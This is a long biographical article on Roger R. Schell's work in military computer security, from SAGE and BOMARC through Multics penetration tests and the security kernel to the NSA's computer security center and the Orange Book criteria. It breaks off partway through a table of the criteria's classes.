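# Roger R. Schell: Air Force officer, founding deputy director of the National Computer Security Center and designer of secure kernels

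## Air defense systems and the MIT doctorate, 1963 to 1971

Roger R. Schell is a retired US Air Force colonel and computer scientist who has spent most of his career working on how to build a computer that keeps data secret even when a capable adversary has written or altered some of its software. In the early 1970s he proposed the security kernel, a small part of an operating system that enforces a security policy whatever other programs do. He later became founding deputy director of the center at the National Security Agency (NSA) that issued the Orange Book, the US standard for rating secure computers, and he led the development of a commercial kernel built to the Orange Book's highest class. Much of the record of his career comes from his own recollections, which Yost (2012) recorded in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* for the Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota.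 Some of the events had happened almost fifty years earlier, and his dates do not always match documents from the time.

Schell grew up in Montana and studied electrical engineering at Montana State. The Air Force then paid for his master's degree at Washington State, which he finished in 1963, and sent him to its Electronic Systems Division at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts to work on the radars of a new missile warning system. Few officers there could program, so the computer work tended to fall to him. By the mid-1960s he was managing software for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the network of radars and blockhouse-sized computers that directed the defense of North America against bombers, and for its transistorized backup, BUIC. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968) explains that planners wanted a backup because a first salvo of missiles might destroy the SAGE centers,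 many of which stood near bomber bases.

His first quarrel there was over how the contractor, System Development Corporation, kept track of the SAGE programs. Each site ran its own version, and the company could not reliably tell them apart. Schell kept a deck of test cards and found a couple of months later that it ran on neither the new version nor the supposedly unchanged old one. He then locked the master decks in safes whose combination only he knew. When an officer warned that a third of the programmers would quit, Schell replied, according to the account he gave Yost, that the right third would be leaving.

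### The BOMARC report

BOMARC was a nuclear-armed anti-aircraft missile that a SAGE center steered from the ground. It could fly as far as 400 miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Someone in the Air Force asked how anyone could be sure that such a missile would go only where it should. A study group wrote a report saying that the existing safeguards were enough, citing the operators' keys and switches. As manager of the SAGE software, Schell had to sign the report.

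Schell refused to sign the report. He told Yost that the keys were not wired to the missile but were inputs to a computer, which issued the launch command. A faulty or doctored program could therefore launch a missile whatever the operators did with their keys, or send it to the wrong place. The report's defenders answered that people with doctorates had written it. They also needed the signature of Schell's superior, who would not sign unless Schell did. By Schell's account, the report was eventually corrected to admit the problem, but the system stayed the same. The reviewers had wanted someone to read the program and certify that it did its job and nothing else. Schell held that nobody knew how to do that, however many people read it.

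The account of the refusal comes from Schell's memory, but the danger was real and the Air Force already knew something of it. Ray's *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, a declassified Air Defense Command history, describes a safety survey of January 1962 which found that one knowledgeable person who was disturbed or disloyal might be able to launch the newer, solid-fuel BOMARC alone. One way was to put a false track, marked hostile, onto certain computer tapes. The command tightened its control of the tapes and required two people to be present at the vulnerable equipment. In July 1963 it added a cruder safeguard, a blank telephone plug with a red streamer at least ten inches long, which blocked the data input at the missile site until the duty officer pulled it out.

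Schell reviewed the safety report some time after that. If the plug was still in use, he overstated his case in saying that the computer alone controlled the launch, since an officer at the site had to pull the plug first. But pulling it did not check the program, and the missile's launch and course then depended on signals from software that no one could vouch for.

The Air Force was particularly worried about what Schell calls subversion, in which an adversary deliberately plants hidden functions in software or hardware while it is being built, delivered or maintained. The typical hidden function is a trap door, which gives anyone who knows about it access that the system should refuse. Suppose a login program compares each password with a list, and a disloyal programmer adds a line that also admits anyone who types a certain long string. The program will pass every ordinary test because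 no tester types the string. Schell knew of nobody who had built a trap door as a demonstration in the SAGE years, and he thought a demonstration was unnecessary because it was obvious to him that whoever installed one would control the system.

The Air Force let only programmers with security clearances write the software, in closed facilities and from the bare machine up. Schell told Yost that the main reason for this rule was fear of subversion. Clearances make it less likely that a programmer will plant a trap door, but they do not help anyone find one or protect against trap doors in software bought from a company whose staff nobody has investigated. The Air Force was less cautious about telephone lines. It connected SAGE computers holding secret tactics to unencrypted lines, assuming that no adversary knew enough to exploit them.

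### Intelligence data in Southeast Asia

The second episode began with aircraft losses over Vietnam. Schell and others proposed installing BUIC equipment in Southeast Asia so that controllers there could direct fighters as they did at home. Intelligence agencies often knew of missile sites and other threats, but their warnings were passed along by hand and frequently arrived too late. Schell wanted to feed the intelligence straight into the control system.

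That raised the problem of multilevel security, which means letting people with different clearances share one computer without information passing from a higher classification to a lower one. The usual answer was to keep classified and unclassified work on unconnected machines. In this project, the same computer would take in top secret intelligence and put out unclassified data for controlling aircraft. A programming error or a trap door could release far more than anyone intended. The officials who controlled the intelligence refused at first because nobody had ever done it. They agreed when the project adopted their rules, under which highly cleared programmers wrote all the software in a closed environment and the hardware came from a similarly closed source. Schell did not think much of their criteria for good software, but he preferred them to ignoring the problem.

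He told Yost that this happened in 1965, which is too early. A declassified U.S. Air Force report of January 1975, *Southeast Asia Tactical Data Systems Interface*, traces the control center to two incidents in May and June 1966, when American aircraft strayed into China. The center, on Monkey Mountain in South Vietnam, ran manually until December 1967, by which time it and an alternate site in Thailand had BUIC II computers. An NSA system called Iron Horse began supplying the center with intelligence in early 1968. Those dates also fit better with Schell's move to MIT in 1968, which an award for this work made possible.

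Iron Horse was probably the intelligence half of Schell's project, though this is inferred from the details they share. Both involved BUIC computers and the same contractor and agency, and Schell's memory of special machines built in Minneapolis fits the Univac computer that Iron Horse used. *NSA Used UNIVAC Computers* (Gray, 2015) reproduces passages from the NSA's own history that explain how Iron Horse worked. Operators intercepted Morse transmissions that reported aircraft positions, and a computer converted the positions into map coordinates and displayed them on a radar screen. The delay fell from between 12 and 30 minutes to between eight seconds and three minutes.

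An analyst from the Air Force's intercept service then chose which positions to pass to the BUIC computer. If this was Schell's system, the software did not have to decide alone what was safe to pass between classification levels. Schell said his system was probably the first full multilevel system to connect intelligence data to an unclassified environment, but that he had no way of knowing.

### Multics and the thesis

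The Air Force had pressed Schell for years to earn a doctorate, but he disliked being a student. When it left him little choice, he asked for MIT, and the personnel office told him that a graduate of his sort of college could not go there. A general who had congratulated him on his award at a cocktail party made some calls, and MIT admitted him about two weeks before classes began.

Schell arrived at MIT wanting to work on computer security, but Robert Fano, Fernando Corbató and Michael Dertouzos advised him against it as a thesis topic. Fano said security was for students who wanted to remain students forever, because it had no answer. Schell turned to operating systems instead and joined Project MAC, the laboratory that was developing Multics. Jerome Saltzer, then a junior professor, supervised him. Fano later asked him several questions about security in his oral examination, which Schell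 thought unfair.

Multics was a time-sharing system, one large computer that many people used at once from their own terminals. Its designers thought of it as a utility, like electricity, and planned for security from the start because its customers might be strangers or rivals. Two of its mechanisms matter for Schell's later work.

The first is the segment, a named block of memory that holds a program or data. Each segment has its own access rights, so one user may read it, another may read and change it, and a third may do neither. The hardware checks those rights on every access.

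Protection rings, which were built into the hardware of later Multics machines, add a ranking of trust. The core of the operating system runs in the innermost ring, and users' programs run further out. Code in an outer ring cannot alter what belongs to an inner one, and it can call inner code only at entry points the designers provided.

Schell found the protection mechanisms in Multics interesting but irrelevant for military purposes. Segments and rings restrain a user's program, but they offer no protection if an adversary has tampered with the operating system itself. He also found at least one flaw that let him take complete control of the machine. He demonstrated it, and the Multics staff patched it.

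Schell's thesis, *Dynamic Reconfiguration in a Modular Computer System* (1971), describes how to add and remove processors and memory units while the system is running, though biographical notes sometimes class it as a work on security. MIT had set aside one processor and one memory unit for developers. These often sat idle while the public service was overloaded, but moving them to the public service meant shutting Multics down.

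His method was to treat the configuration as a set of bindings, or correspondences, at two levels. A physical memory unit is bound to a range of addresses, and those addresses are bound in turn to some user's information. The second kind of binding changes every few thousandths of a second in normal running. The first had always stayed fixed from startup to shutdown, and Schell worked out how to undo it safely. To remove a memory unit, the system:

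1. strikes the unit's addresses from the list of space it may hand out;
2. moves out any information still stored there;
3. breaks the link between the addresses and the hardware;
4. marks the unit as out of service.

The system had to change the list before emptying the unit, because otherwise another part of Multics might put something new in the unit before the list changed. For information that had to stay in main memory, Schell had the system make a trial copy while other work continued. If the original changed during the copying, the system stopped the other processors and copied it again. To remove a processor, the system gave top priority on it to the "idle process", the program that runs when there is nothing to do, so that no user's work could return to that processor before it halted.

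MIT used the scheme daily, typically lending the developers' equipment to the public service from two to five on weekday afternoons. Schell reported that users noticed no change, even in response time. Because of hardware limits, one memory unit could never be removed, and operators still had to set switches by hand. About one request in a hundred ended in a fatal mistake, which happened about twice a month and interrupted service for some 20 minutes.

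### Dijkstra's layers and the limits of inspection

Schell took two ideas from MIT that bear on his old dispute over BOMARC. One came from Edsger Dijkstra, a visiting Dutch computer scientist with an office about three doors away. Dijkstra taught that a programmer could know a program was free of errors by building it in layers. Each layer relies only on those beneath it, so the programmer can establish that the lowest is correct, then rely on it while checking the next. Schell doubted this and went to argue with him. Dijkstra told him to try it on his current job, rewriting the program that starts Multics from a bare machine.

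The new program ran to about 1,000 lines. Schell loaded the tape and waited at the console for an error message showing where it had crashed. When none appeared, he thought the program had failed too badly even to report an error. Then he saw from the lights that Multics was running, and he suspected that he had loaded the wrong tape. He told Yost that no program of that size had ever worked for him the first time. This is a single anecdote, and a clean start does not prove that a program has no errors. But Dijkstra's influence is clear in the thesis, where Schell bases his model on one of Dijkstra's observations about how computations proceed.

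The other idea came from computability theory. Schell told Yost that there is no effective procedure for taking a body of code and producing a specification of it. The exact result, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

If a procedure could tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a launch command, it could also be used to tell whether any program P ever finishes. One would write a new program that runs P with P's own launch commands blocked, then sends a launch command if P finishes, and apply the procedure to that new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

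Schell took this as the scientific reason for what he had told the BOMARC reviewers from experience. The theorem supports him only in part, because it applies to machines with unlimited memory, while a real computer has a finite number of states that one could in principle check one by one. Schell grants this but replies that there are too many states for it to matter. He is right about the size, since 1,000 bits of memory can take about 10^301 different states, but his reply is a practical argument that does not rest on the theorem. It also applies to complicated hardware as much as to software, although Schell contrasts the two.

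More important for his later work, the theorem rules out only a method that succeeds on every program. It does not rule out one that sometimes returns "don't know" or that rejects some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones. Nor does it prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has a particular property, which the security kernel depends on being able to do. Such a proof is far easier to find if the programmer has kept the program small, built it in layers and stated the property in advance.

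## The Air Force security kernel program, 1971 to 1976

Schell left MIT in 1971 expecting to build management information systems at Hanscom. When he reported for duty, the deputy commander gave him a different job. The Air Force ran computers in the Pentagon for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which did Top Secret work, and for the Air Staff, whose work went no higher than Secret. The Air Force wanted both groups to share files on one machine, which was the multilevel security problem again. Schell told Yost that he had called the problem unsolvable.

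A Defense Department task force had already described the problem Schell faced and called it hard, but it had not given him a way to solve it. Ware (1979), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, says the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) organized the group in October 1967. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired it, and its January 1970 report is known as the Ware Report. The members concluded that security has to be part of a system's design and that software safeguards alone are not enough. For the time being, they thought, teams of experts would have to judge each system case by case.

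### Penetrate and patch

The usual way to secure a system was to have experts break into it, fix the flaws they found, and repeat. James Anderson, a consultant who had served on Ware's task force, was already attacking the Pentagon's General Electric computer when Schell arrived, and he became Schell's teacher. Schell had heard that at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, Anderson's team kept fixing the "last bug" and then finding another. Eventually they planted a trap door to show the sponsors that no amount of such testing would find one. Schell also planted a trap door when he joined Anderson in attacking an intelligence agency's computer. The team also reached machines elsewhere on the agency's network that the owners had thought unreachable.

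Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that after one successful penetration, the owner and manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to it. Anderson estimated that an attacker could find another hole in a system repaired this way with three months' work or less, at a total cost of about $8,000. The estimate is rough, but the panel behind the study knew of no attack team that had ever failed.

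*Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems* (Schell, Downey and Popek, 1973) explained why more testing would not help. An attacker needs only one remaining hole, and a team that fails to break in has shown only that it found no holes, not that none exist. For the time being, the Pentagon gave up on sharing a computer between Secret and Top Secret work. It used separate computers and carried tapes between them in one direction only.

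### The Anderson Report

Schell next hired a panel of people who knew more than he did. Its chairman was Ted Glaser of Case Western Reserve University, who had worked on Multics. Glaser was blind, so Anderson took the notes and wrote what is known as the Anderson report. Other members came from the NSA, two defense contractors, and MITRE, a nonprofit company that did engineering for the Air Force. Schell remembered the panel dragging on for a couple of years, but the report dates its work from February 2 to September 1, 1972.

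By Schell's account, the panel spent most of its time on other ideas, such as software that would recognize classified text by itself and very thorough testing of the kind used on missile targeting programs. He says his proposal, the security kernel, went into the report because nobody had a better one. The members' signed letter is more enthusiastic and urges the Air Force to begin the work without delay. But Schell was paying for the study and had required everyone to sign, so the letter is weak evidence of how convinced they were.

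The idea at the center of the report is the reference monitor. A subject is anything that acts, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can use, such as data, a program or a device. The policy lays down which subjects may use which objects, and how. One can picture it as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted uses, such as "read" or "write", in each cell. The reference monitor checks every attempted use against the policy, and it has to meet three requirements:

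- **Always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, security depends on those programs too, and somebody has to verify them as well.
- **Tamperproof.** Otherwise an attacker can simply change the check.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyze and test it completely, or they have no grounds for saying that it works.

Anderson showed how GCOS III, the operating system on the Pentagon's machine, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or print anything, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and it was not tamperproof, since several teams had broken into it.

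A security kernel is the reference monitor built in a real computer. Anderson used the term for the software alone, but it usually covers the hardware too. Schell told Yost that he could believe in a security kernel only because he had seen Multics, where all information was in segments. The kernel could therefore treat segments as its objects and processes (running programs) as its subjects. It would set the access rights, the hardware would enforce them at each use, and rings would protect the kernel from everything else.

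The report acknowledges that a kernel does not establish who is sitting at a terminal, guard the building or protect the telephone lines, and that it relies on working hardware.

### A worked example

Suppose an officer with a Top Secret clearance starts a text editor in which an adversary has hidden extra code. The kernel labels the running process Top Secret. The segment PLAN is labeled Top Secret and the segment NOTES is labeled Secret. The officer has personal permission to write to both, and a spy with only a Secret clearance can read NOTES.

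1. The editor requests PLAN for reading. The process and the segment are both Top Secret, so the kernel grants the request.
2. The hidden code requests NOTES for writing, in order to copy the plan into it. The process is Top Secret and the segment only Secret, so the kernel refuses.
3. The hidden code issues the write instruction anyway. The hardware finds no write permission for NOTES and stops the instruction.
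4. The hidden code copies the plan into another Top Secret segment, which the kernel allows. The spy gains nothing, because the spy's process is labeled Secret and the kernel will not let it read that segment.

If the system had only personal permissions, step 2 would have succeeded, because the editor runs with the officer's rights. The kernel blocked it without anyone knowing that the editor was malicious. Nobody has to search the editor for hidden functions, which Schell had told the BOMARC reviewers nobody could do. The kernel is somewhat inconvenient, because an officer who wants to write a Secret memo has to work in a separate session labeled Secret.

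The two rules at work here are named after David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE. If L(x) is the label of x, then:

- a subject may read an object only if L(object) ≤ L(subject);
- a subject may write to an object only if L(subject) ≤ L(object).

To move information from object A to object B, a subject must read A and write B. That requires L(A) ≤ L(subject) ≤ L(B), so B's label is at least as high as A's. The same holds at every further step, so information cannot reach a lower label however many programs pass it along. Military labels also include categories for particular topics, so "X ≤ Y" means that X's level is no higher than Y's and that Y includes all of X's categories.

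In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Bell and LaPadula began this work by defining "security" and "compromise" precisely and showing by induction that a system is always secure if it starts in a secure state and each operation takes a secure state to another secure state. An engineer can therefore check the kernel's operations one at a time, without considering every program that might call them. Schell had insisted on a result that held for all possible programs, including attacks the designers had never thought of.

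For Schell, one of the plan's greatest uncertainties was whether anyone could write such a model, so he paid for two. One came from MITRE and the other from Case Western, where Ken Walter (Walters in the interview) worked in Glaser's department. Schell thought the two were equivalent. He suspected that MITRE's became the famous one partly because MITRE also had engineers who could build things.

### Objections and the first kernel

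Schell had first presented the kernel at a small workshop in Princeton. Its organizer, Stockton Gaines, admitted him only after Anderson threatened to stay away. Schell claimed in a short paper that the kernel would enforce the policy even if an adversary wrote the programs running on it. As he remembers it, some people treated this like perpetual motion, desirable but impossible to build. Others said he was just describing an operating system, since operating systems control access to information.

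A security kernel leaves out most of what an operating system does. Schell and his colleagues gave the example of a system that moves blocks of data, called pages, between main memory and disk. The kernel must control changes to the table that records where each page is, because a false entry could give a program access to someone else's data. The code that chooses which page to move out of main memory affects only efficiency, so it can stay outside the kernel and nobody has to verify it.

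The program had to build a kernel to answer the charge of perpetual motion. Lee Schiller of MITRE built the first one on a PDP-11/45, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Schell chose the machine because its hardware had segments and three levels of privilege. In hindsight, Schell believes the kernel would have earned Class A1, the highest rating in the later Orange Book, though he grants that it was a demonstration with limited functions. It did not show that a full time-sharing system could run on a kernel.

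In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) cite a later kernel for DEC's larger VAX computers, whose designers aimed for Class A1 while keeping good performance and compatibility with existing programs. They also cite GEMSOS, which did receive the A1 rating. The workshop's skeptics were therefore wrong that nobody could build a kernel, though it took far longer than Schell had hoped. In January 1973, he and his colleagues expected secure shared systems "in the next few years".

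### Who deserves the credit

Schell says the idea of the kernel was his. He says that John Goodenough, a mathematician in his office, suggested the name after a colonel had advised Schell not to put his own name on an unpopular idea. He credits the terms "subject" and "object" to a paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. He is probably right only about "object", because Lampson called the active party a "domain" in his 1971 paper. "Subject" appears in a 1972 paper by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, from which Anderson took the report's example of an access table.

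Documents from the time spread the credit more widely. Anderson wrote that the report combined the members' contributions, and he thanked Schell for his, but he did not attribute the kernel to anyone. Schell himself wrote in 1973 that the three requirements were based on the work of people like Lampson. Weissman, a panel member, had pursued a similar idea before the panel met. In *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System*, he set out to isolate the security mechanism within the system so that people could scrutinize it for correctness.

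In *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by Multics veterans, Van Vleck (2025) credits research led by Schell with producing explicit models of the military's rules. No other participant quoted here confirms or disputes that the kernel was Schell's idea. Most likely, several of the parts already existed and Schell combined them by giving the small, isolated mechanism a fixed military policy to enforce and segments to enforce it on.

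### Breaking into Multics

Honeywell was by then selling Multics. Schell recalls that the company ran a full-page newspaper advertisement describing it as secure enough for a company's most sensitive data. The Air Force proposed a joint project to improve the security of Multics for the Pentagon. Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough, so Schell's office set out to prove that it was not.

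Paul Karger, a lieutenant who had worked on Multics as an MIT undergraduate, wrote up the results with Schell in 1974, and they reprinted the report with their retrospective. They suspected that the design of Multics was sound but that its builders had implemented it unevenly, so they looked for one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. This took less than half of one person's time. They bought time on MIT's machine, as other customers could, and rehearsed their attacks on an Air Force machine before trying them at MIT.

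A program that tested the protection hardware once a minute ran for 1,100 hours over a year and found no failed components. It did find a design error that let a rare combination of instructions skip the access check. Honeywell indicated that a modification made at MIT, and later copied to every other site, had introduced the error. The team had wanted to find one weakness in the software and found three. With these it could impersonate any user, including the system administrator, and alter the records that might have exposed the intrusion.

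Honeywell was about to replace this model with the 6180. The team found and exploited a flaw in the new system in less than five hours of work. On September 14, 1973, it used the flaw to print a message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. The message quoted a Honeywell press release that wrongly said the Air Force had certified Multics as secure. Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974.

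The team also planted a trap door, disabled so it could do no harm, in the 6180 development system at MIT. Honeywell then unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell write that an audit at General Motors found it about a year after their report. According to Multicians, a website run by Multics veterans, nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180. Karger and Schell's account is more credible, because they planted the trap door and can cite a history of the General Motors site that describes the find. But it seems to conflict with their statement that they left no trap doors behind when the analysis ended.

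They also described a trap door that nobody could find by reading the operating system's source code. An adversary would plant it in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler would insert the trap door whenever it compiled the operating system, and would copy the hidden code into every new version of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was this report.

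Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was significantly better than other systems of its day but that nobody could certify it as secure. They judged it fit for Secret and Top Secret work in a closed setting, and a good base for building a kernel.

### The password demonstration and the new controls

Honeywell's engineers still did not want to add multilevel controls, which they estimated would make every job take four times as long. According to Schell, a vice president agreed to share the cost if the Air Force could show that it had penetrated the system. Schell invited him and his staff to Hanscom and connected a terminal to the MIT machine. Karger typed a command, and the terminal printed a visitor's password. The visitors' system administrator objected that Karger could have found it in the trash at MIT. Schell had the administrator change his own password and write the new one down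 for the vice president, and Karger then printed the new password.

Only Schell tells this story, but it is believable. Multics stored passwords only in scrambled form, and Peter Downey of Schell's office had worked out how to unscramble them. Critics accused Schell of staging a drama, and he admits there was some truth in the charge.

Honeywell paid half the cost and DARPA the other half. Honeywell's engineers worked from the Case Western model because it was ready first, and MITRE later showed that the result also fitted Bell and LaPadula's rules. Schell says that the new version ran slightly faster than the standard one because the engineers had also cleaned up other code. Any slowdown from the controls was therefore smaller than the speedup from the cleanup.

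Honeywell put the controls into the standard product for every customer, which it is unlikely to have done if they had slowed the system fourfold. This supports Schell on the main point. In *Lessons for information security from Multics*, Lippard (2007), who later fixed bugs and ran tests for the security project, also attributes the improvements to the Air Force's attacks. The Pentagon installed Multics and could finally run both levels of work on one machine.

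### Toward a kernel for Multics

The new controls enforced the right policy, but they were part of an operating system far too large to verify. MIT, Honeywell, MITRE and the Air Force therefore began designing a kernel to go underneath Multics. Schell's former supervisor, Jerome Saltzer, led MIT's part.

Locking a shared table can leak information. If a Top Secret program reads a Secret table while a Secret program is updating it, the reader would normally lock the table so that it could not change partway through. But the Secret program can detect whether the table is locked, so a malicious Top Secret program could send it a message by locking and unlocking the table in a pattern. David Reed and Rajendra Kanodia of MIT solved this with event counts, which let the reader detect changes without altering anything the writer can see. The writer advances a counter whenever it changes the table.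 The reader checks the counter before and after reading, and reads again if the number has changed.

The Air Force also paid Honeywell for a secure communications processor, SCOMP, to handle the lines into the future Multics. Honeywell used extra hardware to add segments and rings to an ordinary minicomputer, which Schell hoped would show manufacturers that they didn't have to start over. He found some of the money in funds meant for paper and printer ribbons. The Multics kernel was never completed, and SCOMP later became a separate product.

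A contract called SACDIN applied the kernel to missile control. The Strategic Air Command wanted to send new targets to its Minuteman missiles electronically, and its main concern was that nobody could alter them on the way. Bell and LaPadula's rules do not prevent such changes, because they let a Secret program overwrite Top Secret data. Ken Biba of MITRE reversed the rules for this project. His labels show how trustworthy data is, and a less trusted program may not write to more trusted data.

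When the Air Force asked for bids on a system with a security kernel, the industry protested that nobody could deliver one, and the Air Force withdrew the request. Schell's superiors ordered him to remove every mention of a security kernel. He says he replaced the term with another, left the requirements unchanged, and reissued the request. IBM, which had protested the loudest, won the contract and hired Biba to lead the kernel work. Decades later, Schell saw the system still running at a missile site.

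### Cancellation

The Pentagon's research office had tried to cut the program every year. Schell remembers the office objecting at first that a kernel was impossible, and later that a kernel, "even if successful, would not be useful", because officials there thought time-sharing was a waste of computers. He kept the work going with money from other programs. The Air Force did not want to pay for solving a problem that the Army and Navy also had. In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered the computer security work to stop, including the Multics kernel, which existed only as a specification and a fairly detailed design.

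Schell puts the total cost from 1971 to 1976 at about $9 million, including SCOMP. The Anderson panel had budgeted $8 million through 1978 for its main line of development. That work was supposed to end with an Air Force customer using a secure general-purpose system. When the order came, Schell already had his next assignment, as a student at the Air War College.

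## The National Computer Security Center and the Orange Book, 1977 to 1984

Students at the Air War College in Alabama could meet one of their requirements by writing a paper for the Air Force's annual symposium there. Schell used his, *Computer Security: the Achilles' heel of the electronic Air Force?* (1979), to defend the program that the Air Force had just cancelled. He wrote it for officers who depended on computers but knew little about them, and he told Yost that he wanted them to ask a question they would not otherwise have asked.

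### The "Achilles' Heel" article

The article opens with an imaginary briefing in which a KGB officer tells Soviet officials that nearly every American defense secret is stored on a computer and that the Soviets can request the ones they want. He says the Americans have a remedy, the security kernel, but have stopped work on it and will not resume until they catch someone exploiting the weakness.

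Schell then compared computers with the cipher machines of the Second World War. The Germans knew of no way to break Enigma, so they kept trusting it while the British read their messages. He concluded that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security". He thought computers were more dangerous, because someone listening to radio traffic has to wait for an important message, while someone who has broken into a computer can choose what to read and can also change it.

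The next step was to distinguish two ways of using a computer. In "dedicated mode", everyone who can use the machine has clearance for everything on it, and guards and fences keep other people out. In "multilevel mode", the computer itself has to keep some users away from some data. A commander therefore needed to know whether any failure or subversion of the computer could compromise security. If it could, security depended on the computer's internal controls.

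Schell's evidence that those controls did not work came from "tiger teams", groups with official permission to attack a system. He used only cases in which he had taken part, and in every one the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days:

- An IBM 370 held confidential Air Force purchasing information. The team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it, leaving no trace.
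- When someone logged in to the Pentagon's GCOS system, it copied part of the password list into main memory and left the copy where a user could print it.
- Multics checked whether a user's request was permitted and then carried it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps.

- Another installation relied on a program that separated classified jobs from unclassified ones. The team submitted an unclassified job, took over the operating system, and altered the separating program so that it kept hidden copies of classified jobs for the team to collect later.

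Schell warned readers not to infer from these cases which flaws or manufacturers were worst. The cases did not need to be a fair sample, since one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that a system is secure.

Schell expected the greater danger to come when tiger teams began failing to break into systems, because people would take that as proof the systems were secure. Trying every possible program against a large computer would take until the sun burned out. Repairs often contained flaws of their own, and an attacker could practice on another computer of the same model. A trap door was even harder to find, and the one his team planted in Multics took fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000.

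The Air Force could avoid the problem by staying in dedicated mode, but that meant buying separate computers or clearing every user for everything. Clearing everyone also gave more people access to secrets, which raised the chance that one of them was disloyal. Schell wanted the Air Force to forbid multilevel operation without a sound technical basis, write explicit military controls into new systems, and restart the kernel program. He thought a full prototype needed about $10 million more over four years.

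To show that a kernel was practical, he cited the 1,000-instruction test kernel and the new Multics controls, which slowed the machine by less than 1 percent. That figure is probably more reliable than his later recollection of a slight speedup. He went too far in calling the kernel's design "penetration-proof". The proofs concerned a mathematical model, and he acknowledged that matching the running code to that model had relied more on careful engineering and testing than on proof. He also mentioned that a tiger team had failed to break the test kernel, though by his own argument this is very weak evidence that the kernel was secure.

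Getting the article published took some maneuvering. Schell remembered that the NSA had tried to classify the Anderson report after he mailed it out, so he wrote the article on an unclassified Air Force computer in Rome, New York, over an open telephone line. A CIA case officer and an NSA engineer in his class commented on drafts. The Pentagon's reviewers still refused to release it. A colonel who had earlier found money for SCOMP pressed them for reasons, and they sent a list of references to remove. Schell removed them, which barely changed the argument, but the reviewers then declared the article classified.

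Schell pointed out that six months of the computer's backup tapes now contained the paper along with the laboratory's other work, and that somebody would have to destroy them all. He advised the laboratory to ask what in the paper would harm the country and which official had classified it. By his account, nobody answered before the deadline, and the paper went to press. No other participant's account is available to check his, and he was guessing when he attributed the objections to embarrassment.

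### A center at the NSA

After the War College, the Air Force proposed Schell for a job at DARPA. His interviewer wanted him to agree that Ada, the Defense Department's new programming language, could solve the computer security problem. Schell would not, and word came back that he was not technically qualified. He instead taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, where he continued his research on kernels.

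Meanwhile Steve Walker, who had funded some of the Multics work at ARPA, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and changed the government's approach. Steven Lipner, who had worked on the Air Force program at MITRE, describes the change in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Under the earlier plan, the government would specify a secure system and a contractor would build it. Walker wanted the government to publish criteria and rate the products that computer companies were already selling on the general market.

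In the last months of the Air Force program, Schell attended meetings where the services and agencies discussed a joint center to do the rating. The only strong agreement he could recall was that the center could go anywhere except the NSA. The NSA kept its own secrets on closed, separate machines, so it had no urgent need for multilevel systems. The services expected it to set a standard that nobody could meet.

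Walker proposed housing the center at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, did not believe the bureau would do the job adequately. Walker later recalled that when he put the idea to Inman in August 1980, the admiral pounded his desk and promised to go to the president to stop it. Inman then offered to house the center at the NSA. He accepted Walker's condition that it not work like the agency's communications security branch, which protected messages with codes, designed equipment in secret and told manufacturers exactly what to build. The center's governing directive called for an organization separate from that branch.

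According to one of its own guides, the National Computer Security Center was founded in January 1981 as the Department of Defense Computer Security Center. It was renamed in 1985, after Schell had left.

Schell was expecting a post in Los Angeles overseeing safety for space and missile launches, a job whose last few holders had become generals. His personnel officer told him the assignment was final and he could buy a house. Within a week, the Air Force chief of staff assigned him by letter to the NSA as the center's deputy director. Walker had suggested him to Inman. When Schell called to ask why, Walker said Schell hadn't wanted to be a general anyway.

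Schell had heard that the center had 35 people, but when he arrived, the director, George Cotter, handed him a list of 35 names of people who worked all over the Washington area. Cotter also had a full-time job running the NSA's own computing and proposed to meet once a week, so Schell, as deputy director, had to find offices, bring the people together and recruit more. Mel Klein later took over as full-time director and stayed for the rest of Schell's time there.

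His boss explained that the NSA had always built its own hardware and software, but its systems had become too complicated for that. The agency would have to buy commercial products, which it could trust no more than if they had come from the KGB. Schell's job was to determine which ones could safely hold the agency's most sensitive data. Schell had the impression that his boss did not think this was possible.

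### What the classes required

MITRE had already been working on criteria. Grace Nibaldi's 1979 draft had seven levels, and all but the lowest two required extensive controls based on classification labels. Schell and Dan Edwards, an NSA engineer who had served on the Anderson panel, started with the requirements for resisting subversion, then removed requirements until the lower classes resembled products that companies could already sell.

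The center published the result, formally the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, on August 15, 1983. The Department of Defense (1985) adopted it as a standard with a few changes. The criteria have four divisions, D to A, and seven classes. A higher class keeps the requirements of the classes below it and adds features, evidence that the features work, or both. The table also gives the examples Schell used in a May 1982 talk, as Lipner reports them.

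| Class | Main features added | Main evidence added | Schell's examples in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | None, because the system has failed to qualify for a higher class | Products nobody had evaluated |
| C1 | Users log in and can limit who may use their files | Testers find no obvious way around the controls | Unix and other mature systems |
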